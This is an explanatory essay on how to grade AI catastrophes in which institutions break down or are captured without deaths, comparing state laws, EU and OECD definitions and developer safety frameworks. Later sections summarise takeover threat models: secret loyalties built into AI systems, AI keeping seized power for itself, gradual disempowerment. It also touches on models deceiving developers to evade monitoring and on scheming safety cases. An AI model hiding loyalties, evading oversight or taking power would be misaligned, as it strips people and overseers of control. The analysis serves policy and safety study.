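# Scoring the severity of AI catastrophes when institutions fail without physical destruction

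## What a severity score measures

A severity score is a number or grade for how bad an event would be if it happened. Governments use such scores to decide which emergencies to prepare for, and AI developers and regulators use them to decide which harms from an AI system count as catastrophic. Most scores are based on deaths and financial losses. These measures suit earthquakes and explosions better than events in which a society loses its courts, elections or public records but almost nobody dies.

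Two invented cities have a million people each. In the first, bombing kills 3,000 people and wrecks a third of the housing. The council moves into a school, judges hear cases in a church hall, pensions arrive a week late, and the election takes place on schedule. In the second city, nobody has died and every building still stands, but the land register and payroll files have become unreadable. Unpaid police have stopped coming to work, and judges cannot tell which of their own past rulings are genuine. Two candidates claim to be mayor, and there is no institution left whose vote count both would accept.

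The bombed city is worse off in deaths, by 3,000 to none, and probably in repair costs. But the intact city is far worse off in the share of residents who can enforce a contract, draw a pension or vote a mayor out. A scorer who counts only deaths and repair costs will put the intact city close to zero because of that choice of measure. The scorer needs to defend the choice, for example by arguing that stopped institutions are bad only through the deaths and poverty that follow.

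Physical destruction includes deaths, injuries and damage to buildings, equipment, land or infrastructure. Institutional damage is the loss of a society's ability to govern itself, keep order, apply law, deliver services or establish facts. Real disasters usually involve both.

### Institutions, breakdown and capture

An institution is a set of rules together with the people and offices that apply them, such as a court system, a pension agency or a land registry. A builder can order timber on thirty days' credit from a merchant he has never met because both know that a court would make him pay. A retired nurse gets her pension each month because an office has kept forty years of contribution records and a bank acts on that office's instructions. A president who has lost an election leaves office partly because everyone, including the army, accepts the same count. A couple can safely buy a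 house because a registry certifies who owns it, so they don't have to rely on the seller's word.

Institutions can fail people in two ways. In institutional breakdown, the institution no longer performs its function. For example, an AI system that manages the pension agency's records might corrupt them, so that staff can no longer tell whom they owe what, and payments stop. In institutional capture, the institution still works but no longer answers to the people it exists to serve. Pension payments might go out on time every month while whoever controls the AI system uses it to strike critics of the government off the list, and no judge or legislator can find this out or reverse it.

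Capture is harder to score than breakdown. Someone who tracks the number of pensions paid each month will notice a breakdown within weeks but may never notice capture.

### Severity without likelihood

A severity score leaves out how likely the event is. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country, plots impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic and a national power outage the same top grade for impact, "catastrophic", but officials put the chance of the pandemic at 5–25% within five years and consider the power outage low-likelihood. For malicious acts such as cyber attacks, they assess likelihood over only two years because those threats change faster.

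Scoring severity separately from probability helps prevent the common mistake of lowering a scenario's severity score because it seems far-fetched. It also lets scorers give severity more weight where that seems right. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide for business, treats severity as the predominant factor in human rights risk and gives probability a secondary role, mainly in deciding what to address first.

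The United Nations judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), non-binding guidance on assessing AI systems for their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, uses the same three criteria but calls them scale, scope and reversibility. These names can mislead. Many readers would expect "scale" to mean size, but it means how serious the harm is, and "scope" covers both the number of people and the time frame. Four headings would be clearer: the number affected, the depth of harm to each, persistence (how long the harm lasts and how hard it is to stop) and the chance of recovery.

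The two cities differ under every heading. In the damaged city, 3,000 people suffered the deepest harm, death, and many more were injured or left homeless. In the intact city, nearly all of the million residents have lost something, though the losses are uneven because only richer residents can hire guards. For democracy and the rule of law, the Council of Europe suggests looking at widespread and long-lasting effects, which would raise the intact city's score. For human rights, it also gives weight to grave harm to a few people.

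Recovery needs the most care because the word covers two different things. For people, the United Nations defines it as restoring them to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, and counts financial compensation only so far as money can do that. By this test, no one can remedy a death. A city's function recovers when it returns to the baseline, which is what would have happened without the event, or when an acceptable substitute replaces it. For example, a new electoral commission may serve as well as the old one. The bombed city cannot bring back its 3,000 dead, but it still has a council to organise the rebuilding, and some cities bombed in the Second World War regained their populations within decades. The intact city has lost the bodies that would organise a repair.

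For services, one can fold several of these parts into a single quantity. In discussing interruptions to the water supply, the UK government notes that the impact depends on how many people lose water and how long engineers need to restore it. Adding the share of the service lost gives functional loss:

functional loss = share of the function lost × people affected × time until recovery

If the intact city's courts lose 90% of their capacity for two years, the functional loss is 0.9 × 1,000,000 × 2, or 1.8 million person-years of court service. Courts that run 10% below capacity for eighteen years produce the same figure, though few people would call the two equally bad. The product therefore doesn't show how deep the loss was. It also has no finite value if the courts never recover, unless the scorer picks a cut-off date.

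Harms with no clear start are also hard to score. The UK government separates acute risks, which are sudden events with a beginning and an end, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It grades the impact of acute risks from 1 to 5 but assesses chronic risks by another method, and it classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic. A slow capture of a country's courts would therefore probably not get a score comparable to a flood's. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) argues that research on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, has a related problem. Researchers have concentrated on discrete events that lead directly to disaster, it argues, and have neglected slower and more indirect routes, including the absence or failure of institutions.

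### What scholars mean by collapse

Societal collapse is the closest thing to an established top grade for institutional damage, and much of the recent work on defining it comes from climate research. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) define collapse as a society's loss of the capacity to maintain essential governance functions, especially keeping people safe, upholding the rule of law and supplying basics like water and food. Violence and scarcity may accompany collapse, but the definition does not require them.

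*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines societal collapse more strictly, as significant sociopolitical fragmentation or state failure combined with a loss of capital and of "systems identity" (roughly, whatever makes the society recognisably the same one). The loss must be significant, enduring and relatively rapid. The paper adds that collapse can lead to large increases in death and disease. Its separate terms for global catastrophe do depend on a share of the population dying, at thresholds it calls partly arbitrary.

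Suppose technicians restore the intact city's records from a backup after three weeks. On the wording of Steel and colleagues, one could argue that the city had collapsed for those three weeks. For Kemp and colleagues it had not, since the loss did not endure. If the paralysis instead lasts five years, the city has collapsed under Steel and colleagues' governance definition, but whether it has collapsed under Kemp and colleagues' definition depends on what "capital" means. The city has kept all its buildings and machines, so it may not qualify if capital means only those, but it has lost a great deal if capital includes records, skills and working organisations. Steel and colleagues also let collapse unfold over a century or more, which is hard to reconcile with Kemp and colleagues' requirement of speed.

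Older scholarship tends to define collapse in political terms. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, quoted in *The risk of climate ruin*, saw collapse as fundamentally sociopolitical and defined it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity. The geographer Jared Diamond used a similar definition but also included a drastic fall in population.

None of these definitions covers capture well. A captured state may keep the streets safe and the shops full. The governance definition can cover such a state only through the words "rule of law", and the stricter test may not cover it at all, because the state has neither fragmented nor failed. A later definition, in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, has the same gap. It describes a steep decline in a society's material and organisational capacities to perform essential functions,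 and gives food, housing and security as examples. But it usefully separates the variable that declines from the threshold below which basic function is lost, and any severity scale needs both.

### Scales and anchors

Steel and colleagues rank collapse by how widespread it is. In local collapse, vulnerable places fail while civilisation elsewhere largely adapts. They note that other researchers have suggested the Syrian civil war as an example, but that war destroyed both buildings and government, so we can't use it to separate the two kinds of damage. In what they call the broken world, failure is widespread and the surviving states function poorly. In global collapse, no functioning nation states remain.

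Such a ranking is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. It ranks global collapse as worse than the broken world but doesn't show how much worse. Averaging the levels assumes that the steps between them are equal, which no one has established.

Each step on a logarithmic scale multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, often ten, so a few levels can cover the range from a road accident to a world war. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, put the deaths from COVID-19 at 6–20 million, about 0.1% of humanity, and note that a global catastrophe, as they define it, would be at least 100 times larger, which is at least two levels higher on a scale with steps of ten. The likelihood bands in the UK register are also logarithmic, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before.

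An anchor is the description or number that fixes what a level means. Without anchors, one scorer may call an event "moderate" while another calls the same event "severe". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that one "moderate" rating officially means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A cyber attack on water infrastructure gets the same rating, even though recovery could take several months.

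A small invented scale puts the pieces together.

| Level | Deaths | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | Hearings run some weeks late |
| 2 | 11–100 | Courts in one district close for some months |
| 3 | 101–1,000 | No court in the city can enforce a ruling for a year |
| 4 | 1,001–10,000 | No court can enforce a ruling, and nobody has a workable way to restore them |

The deaths column is logarithmic, but the courts column is only ordinal because damage to courts has no natural unit to multiply by ten. If the bombed city's hearings run a few weeks late, it scores 4 for deaths and 1 for courts. The intact city scores 0 for deaths and either 3 or 4 for courts, depending only on the prospects of recovery. Comparing scores across columns adds a value judgement, because it treats a year without enforceable rulings as about as bad as several hundred deaths. The numbering makes this judgement easy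 to overlook.

### The order of work

Scoring an event comes down to seven tasks, and mistakes in the early ones are hard to repair later.

1. Fix the purpose. A regulator deciding when a developer must report an incident needs one clear threshold. A planner comparing floods with failed elections needs graded levels.
2. Describe the scenario, including the place, the duration and the baseline. The UK government uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. Scorers who picture different versions of an event will disagree without knowing why.
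3. Choose the dimensions, meaning the kinds of harm to score separately. The UK government has seven: human welfare, essential services, economic, behavioural, security, international order and environmental. None bears the name of democracy or the rule of law, though parts of both could fit under several. Overlap invites double counting, as when a scorer enters the same unpaid pensions under both economic loss and institutional damage.
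4. Estimate recovery: who could restore each function, with what resources, and how long they would need.
5. Measure each dimension against its anchors.
6. Combine the results, or leave them as a harm profile, the plain list of scores on all dimensions. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from an earlier edition of the register, scored each dimension from 0 to 5 on the scope, scale and duration of harm and merged the scores into one. In the 2026 guide the most severe consequences across the dimensions drive the impact score, so a very high score on one dimension need not sink in an average.
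7. Test the score by changing the doubtful assumptions and having other people score the same scenario. The UK government sends its assessments to panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, partly to avoid groupthink.

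## What laws, AI developers and researchers count as catastrophic

Definitions of an AI catastrophe differ partly because people wrote them for different purposes. A legislator who wants to fine a company needs a definition based on facts that a lawyer can prove in court. An agency that collects incident reports wants them within days, before anyone knows how bad the damage is. Researchers deciding what to study can use wider and vaguer terms, since nobody is penalized if they misclassify an event.

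To compare the definitions, suppose an interior minister runs his ministry's files through one of the most capable AI models on the market. Over eight months he uses it to find pretexts for removing unfriendly judges, strikes 400,000 opposition voters off the electoral register, and wins an election that nobody outside his office can check. Nobody dies, no building is damaged, and pensions arrive on time. This is plainly institutional capture, but most of the definitions do not cover it.

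### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Three US states have laws on the most powerful AI models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls their definitions of "catastrophic risk" virtually identical. California came first with *California SB 53* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed a rewritten text in March 2026. In July 2026, Capitol News Illinois reported the signing of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

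The laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of these things:

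- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a model's escape from its developer counts only together with the casualties or the property loss. Summaries sometimes obscure this requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, so an escape would seem to count by itself.

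The minister's takeover fails almost every part of the test. It causes no casualties, and eight months of transfers and deletions are hard to call a single incident. The minister is the model's user and supervises its work, so the model neither acts without human oversight nor evades its user's control. If police loyal to the minister shot 60 protesters, the takeover still might not qualify, because the model would have done none of the things on the list. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the US federal government, and someone who captures a legislature can often make his later acts lawful.

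Breakdown is somewhat more likely to count as catastrophic under these laws. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent had corrupted the intact city's land register and payroll files. The billion-dollar threshold is equivalent to $1,000 for each of the city's million residents. All three states define property as tangible or intangible, so lost land titles might reach the threshold, and perhaps lost pension rights too. Courts being unable to sit would add nothing to the total, nor would a fall in share prices, which all three laws exclude.

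California's legislators considered a version of SB 53 that suited institutional damage better than the enacted law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes that version as counting harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law kept only the single incident. Two analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee give the casualty threshold as more than 100 people at an earlier stage and more than 50 later. For institutional damage, removing "course of conduct" mattered more than lowering the threshold, because capture usually is a course of conduct. New York's legislators made a similar choice when they amended their state's frontier AI law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced an older term for harm with "catastrophic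 risk" and specified a single incident.

California may also be slow to correct its definition of "catastrophic risk". Its law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not that of "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, officials may recommend changes to any part of their state's act.

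### Reports that must arrive within days

The state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", a second, wider category. It includes a single death or injury from loss of control over a model. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

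New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. The shorter deadline is workable because a reasonable belief is much easier to reach than proof. All three states require developers to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but they have no such rule for an imminent risk to an election.

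The European Union's AI Act also relies on incident reports, but its definition has no casualty or dollar threshold. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the four outcomes that make an incident "serious":

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
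- serious harm to property or the environment.

Any one of the four is enough. Harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment must be serious, but a breach of fundamental rights need not be. Under the Act's wording, the minister's purge of the register probably counts if he picked out voters by their politics. An AI system that wrongly rejected a single job applicant because of her religion might count too. The definition can therefore include capture, but it gives a scorer no way to rank its severity.

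BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out a two-day deadline for developers to report that their general-purpose model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Nobody can know after two days whether a city's payment records are gone for good, so a developer must either miss the deadline or risk reporting as irreversible an outage that engineers fix in three weeks. Requiring irreversibility also excludes long disruptions that end in repair, however many people they affect.

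The same draft guidance covers "widespread infringement", which concerns harm to the collective interests of individuals. Freshfields describes this as a cross-border category, so a takeover inside one country would probably fall outside it, even though the category seems closer to institutional damage. The minister would have trouble suppressing a report of a serious incident, because the company behind a model as capable as his would probably have to inform the EU's AI Office under a separate duty that Freshfields describes. The company could do so only after finding out what he was doing.

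The EU uses much broader terms for planning than for reporting. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety chapter that companies can sign. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", not to the AI systems that others build on those models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this wider search covers fundamental rights and societal well-being, including harm to democratic processes. A developer who followed the Code carefully could record the minister's takeover as a risk scenario and plan against it.

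At least one developer has adopted the same vocabulary. Its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) treats a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to people's health, security or basic rights, or to "society at large". This definition covers nearly every kind of harm, but it leaves the developer to decide how much harm to society counts as large-scale.

### The OECD's "AI disaster"

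The OECD's definition of an AI disaster fits institutional breakdown best. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define it as a serious AI incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and that may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. They adapted this from the definitions of disaster used by the United Nations disaster agency and the Red Cross. The paper draws on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, and the OECD's own account, *Name it to tame it*, mentions over 18 months of deliberation.

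Under the OECD's definition, an event must be a serious incident and must disrupt how a society functions. The OECD's list of harms that qualify as serious incidents resembles the EU's, except that violations of rights must also be serious. Neither test sets a threshold for deaths or financial losses. The intact city easily qualifies if an AI system destroyed its records. A series of events can qualify as well as a single one, and the effects may last a long time.

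The minister's takeover passes the first test as a serious violation of rights but may fail the second, because judges still hear cases and pensions still arrive. Whether he has disrupted the functioning of society depends on whether "functioning" includes the ability to remove a government, which the definition doesn't specify. The phrase about coping is also hard to apply, because a captured government has every reason to say it is managing well, whereas a society hit by an earthquake asks for help when it can't manage.

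According to Perset and Aranda, harm to elections may count as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and falls under harm to communities elsewhere. For a serious incident, the disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, while harm to communities only has to be serious. Oddly, a rigged election that a court later annuls could then qualify more easily in a country that doesn't treat elections as critical infrastructure.

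### What developers mean by severe harm

AI companies publish policies that tie safeguards to the harm a model could cause, often with thresholds far higher than those in the state laws. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times California's. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track included whether the harm was measurable and whether it was instantaneous or irremediable. The minister's takeover might well be irremediable, but it would not meet the casualty or dollar threshold. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which had been a separate category since 2023.

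Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023 and since rewritten, originally gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It also required that an AI model directly cause the harm. This requirement is stricter than the state laws' "materially contribute", and it is hard to apply to institutions, where a minister and several hundred obedient officials may stand between the model and the damage.

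Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to covering institutional damage. Since September 2025 it has included harmful manipulation among its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The level therefore still depends on what "severe" means. Mass deception before a referendum might fit, but the minister's case does not, because he can edit the register without persuading anyone.

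*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers found no definition of severe harm in a 2025 safety case from DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind used this one to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the document for three months.

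Elsewhere, DeepMind's researchers had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and had said that society, not the company, should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers answered that society has reached no consensus, so the developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers if outsiders are to check the claim. To finish their work, they adopted a definition from the literature: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The range for deaths is presumably a minimum, since a higher death toll would be at least as severe.

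They then used two accidents to dispute DeepMind's premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code, sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. The first accident passes the reviewers' threshold, but the second reaches less than half of it, so one of their two clearest examples of severe harm doesn't meet the definition they had adopted a few pages earlier. The CrowdStrike case is still enough to challenge DeepMind's premise, but the Knight Capital example shows how easily people slip back to an intuitive sense of "severe" even after they have fixed a number.

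The reviewers also listed manipulation of influential communications and disruption of the financial system among the possible consequences. Their definition counts these only by the casualties or costs they cause.

### What researchers count

Researchers have set thresholds at a global scale. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not amount to a global catastrophe, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. They did not say where between these figures the threshold lies, which was precise enough for a book meant to mark out a field of study. The book also includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a lasting world totalitarian state, a harm that death counts and financial losses only partly measure.

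Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. The words "at least as bad as" could allow institutional damage to count. Someone who thinks permanent worldwide tyranny is worse than 15% of people dying could include it, provided "destructive event" includes a takeover without violence.

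In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. Its organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, within five years. Although the tournament was research, its definition was closer to a legal trigger than to the looser one in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, because the forecasting questions needed answers that anyone could check later.

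| Definition | Deaths | Money | Rights or institutions | Time limit | Single incident only? | Registers the minister's takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: State of California, New York State Senate, Illinois General Assembly | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | None | None | Yes | No |
| Serious incident: European Commission | One | Serious harm to property, no figure | Fundamental rights; critical infrastructure | None, but disruption must be irreversible | An incident or malfunction | Probably, through rights |
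| Systemic risk: European Commission | No figure | No figure | Fundamental rights; democratic processes | None | No | Yes, as a risk to assess beforehand |
| AI disaster: Perset and Aranda | No figure | No figure | Functioning of society | None | No | Doubtful |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | No | No |
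| Google DeepMind | No figure | No figure | Harmful manipulation | None | No | Unclear, since "severe" has no definition |
| External reviewers of DeepMind | 100 to 1,000, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | None | None | Yes | No |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | 10 million | $10 trillion | None | None | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2019 | 15% of humanity | Half of world output | Only by comparison | Over a decade, for output | No | No, unless it spread worldwide |
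| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 10% of humanity | None | None | Five years | No | No |

Definitions that set thresholds for both people and money imply an exchange rate between them. The state laws' thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people dead or seriously injured imply $20 million per person. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figures imply $1 million per death, and OpenAI's imply roughly $100 million per person. These round numbers probably weren't meant to price a life, but a scale that combines thresholds from two of the definitions will weigh people against money inconsistently. None of the definitions gives a rate for a lost election.

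### Why the thresholds are narrow

When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum and explains that the legislature responded by aligning the act with California's. California's legislators wrote that they wanted "standardized, and objective reporting" and did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. Companies can plan around a 50-person threshold, and two officials who apply it to the same event will usually agree.

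DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" because it leaves many terms vague or undefined. Companies that can't tell which events they must report may report far too many, which would make it hard for officials to find the important ones.

The other common argument is about enforcement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only each state's attorney general can enforce these laws. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An attorney general who had to prove that a model had "weakened democracy" would face years of expert testimony on both sides.

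But this argument is weaker than it looks, because the penalties in these acts mostly apply when a developer doesn't publish its safety framework, doesn't report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own rules. No penalty depends simply on having caused a catastrophe. The definition mainly determines which dangers a developer must assess and describe, and a company could assess the danger of election fraud without anyone proving in court that fraud had occurred. Precision matters far more for the duty to report incidents, for which the laws already have a separate definition.

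Political neutrality may be the best reason to define catastrophe by deaths, though the California legislature doesn't include it among its stated reasons. Counting deaths requires no view on who ought to govern. The attorneys general in all three states are elected politicians, and a law that let them declare an election to be an AI catastrophe would give them a dangerous power. The losing side in any close race would ask them to use it. DeepMind's researchers made a related point when they left it to society to define severe harm.

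Still, an official who leaves institutions out has also made a political choice, because a takeover then scores the same as no event. The OECD's remedy is to let each country decide whether elections are critical infrastructure, but the government that decides may be the one that has been captured. The single-incident rule has little to do with neutrality, since legislators could have kept "scheme, or course of conduct" without asking any official to judge an election. Gradual theft or a long series of cyberattacks would then have counted as well. Liu, Lauta and Maas complain that research on existential risk favours sudden, discrete events, and their complaint applies equally to these statutes.

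The EU separates incident reporting from planning better than the US does. Its incident reports depend on listed outcomes, while its planning covers a wider set of dangers, including harm to democratic processes. American legislators could do something similar with little extra burden by leaving the rules on incident reports as they are and requiring developers to assess damage to courts, elections and public records in the safety frameworks they already have to publish.

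## How AI could damage institutions without physical destruction

The minister who purged the electoral register already held office when he turned to AI. Researchers have proposed four broader ways in which AI could damage institutions without physical destruction. A small group might seize power by using AI to do the work of officials and soldiers who would have refused. Governments and companies might need people less and so become less accountable to them. Many smaller harms might weaken a society until a shock causes it to collapse. Or AI might reduce skill and trust inside the institutions that use it. Each account describes a chain of steps, and the evidence stops well before the last one.

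### Seizing power without soldiers or clerks

A coup needs many people to obey, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak the plan. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out. His soldiers did not do it, the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement.

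Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their security tests and turn on the government after delivery. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

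In the first route, an army and a civil service might adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster than staff. The systems would take instructions from the top of the hierarchy, as the staff did. People who might have refused an illegal order would retire or lose their posts, and the leader could then give such an order. Whether the systems carried it out would depend largely on how the developers had trained them to treat illegal orders. This is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

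The argument is weakest where it relies on AI replacing people. Someone has to put AI into the posts that soldiers and officials now hold, and those who would lose out can object while they still have the power to. A coup that starts from a fully automated army is therefore a distant prospect, and the preparations would be easy to notice. But the minister needed to replace only the staff of the office that keeps the electoral register and the one that holds files on judges, perhaps a few hundred people in all. The argument is more convincing for a quiet administrative takeover like this than for a military coup.

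A plotter who uses AI to overthrow a government also has to trust it. The AI will reliably hand him power only if its developers have largely solved the problem of making powerful AI obey. If they haven't, it may keep the power for itself, and he will have dismissed the people who could have kept it in check. Whether the AI obeys matters more for likelihood than for severity, since people lose the ability to remove their rulers either way, though an AI ruler might be harder to outlast than an aging human one.

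The nearest thing to evidence comes from the United States. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) cites press accounts of how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used AI to reshape federal agencies in its first 100 days. The episode suggests that a government may bring in software and dismiss staff quickly, though federal judges blocked some of the office's actions. It does not show software carrying out an order that staff would have refused. The steps from the illegal order onwards are still supported only by argument.

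### Needing people less

In the second account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that current trends and incentives could be enough for AI to gradually erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a plot, a single breakthrough or a hostile machine. People have some of that influence because a modern state needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives even a selfish government reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

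The process starts in the economy, where companies replace workers with AI and then let it make business decisions too, since slow human managers may put a firm at a disadvantage. People account for a smaller share of total income and spending, so producers respond less to what they want. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and some of it exploits people's weaknesses. In politics, the state comes to rely on AI for administration and on AI companies for revenue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the end point as a techno-bureaucratic state that is effective but has no democratic participation. This is institutional capture, even though no particular person or group has taken control.

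The argument depends mostly on the claim that governments that need people less will answer to them less. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who neither work nor fight, and politicians court them because they vote. So people can keep political rights without being economically useful. A defender could reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and that a state run by AI would have far fewer such people.

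Oil states are a partial test, because oil revenue also frees a government from having to tax its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it began pumping oil in the 1970s and has remained one, while several monarchies that grew rich on oil have never held an election that could remove the ruler. If AI revenue follows the same pattern, the condition of a country's institutions when the revenue arrives would matter more than the revenue itself.

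Jedlička himself argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so treat technology as a force that acts on a passive society. Workers who lose their jobs can strike, found parties and vote for limits on automation while their votes still count. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

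Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth slide, but few to expect a mild outcome. He expects conflict, and by "social singularity" he means a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, possibly before it exists. Public order might break down this way, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A scenario used for scoring should therefore include how the people who lose out would respond.

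The evidence mainly covers the first step, the automation of work. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites research showing that language models have begun to automate intellectual work, and says lower wages and higher unemployment might follow. The claim that governments will then neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need rests on analogy and reasoning about incentives.

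### Small harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers harms that people usually treat as ethical issues, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses. Her "accumulative hypothesis" is that a series of these harms could gradually weaken a society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

She divides the process into stages. AI first causes local disturbances. These spread through connected systems; a data breach, for example, can harm a bank and then its borrowers. The disturbances then reinforce one another, and each leaves society less able to repair the next. Finally, a disturbance that a healthy society would have absorbed pushes the weakened society past a threshold.

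Her illustration is set in an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust hampers every effort to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

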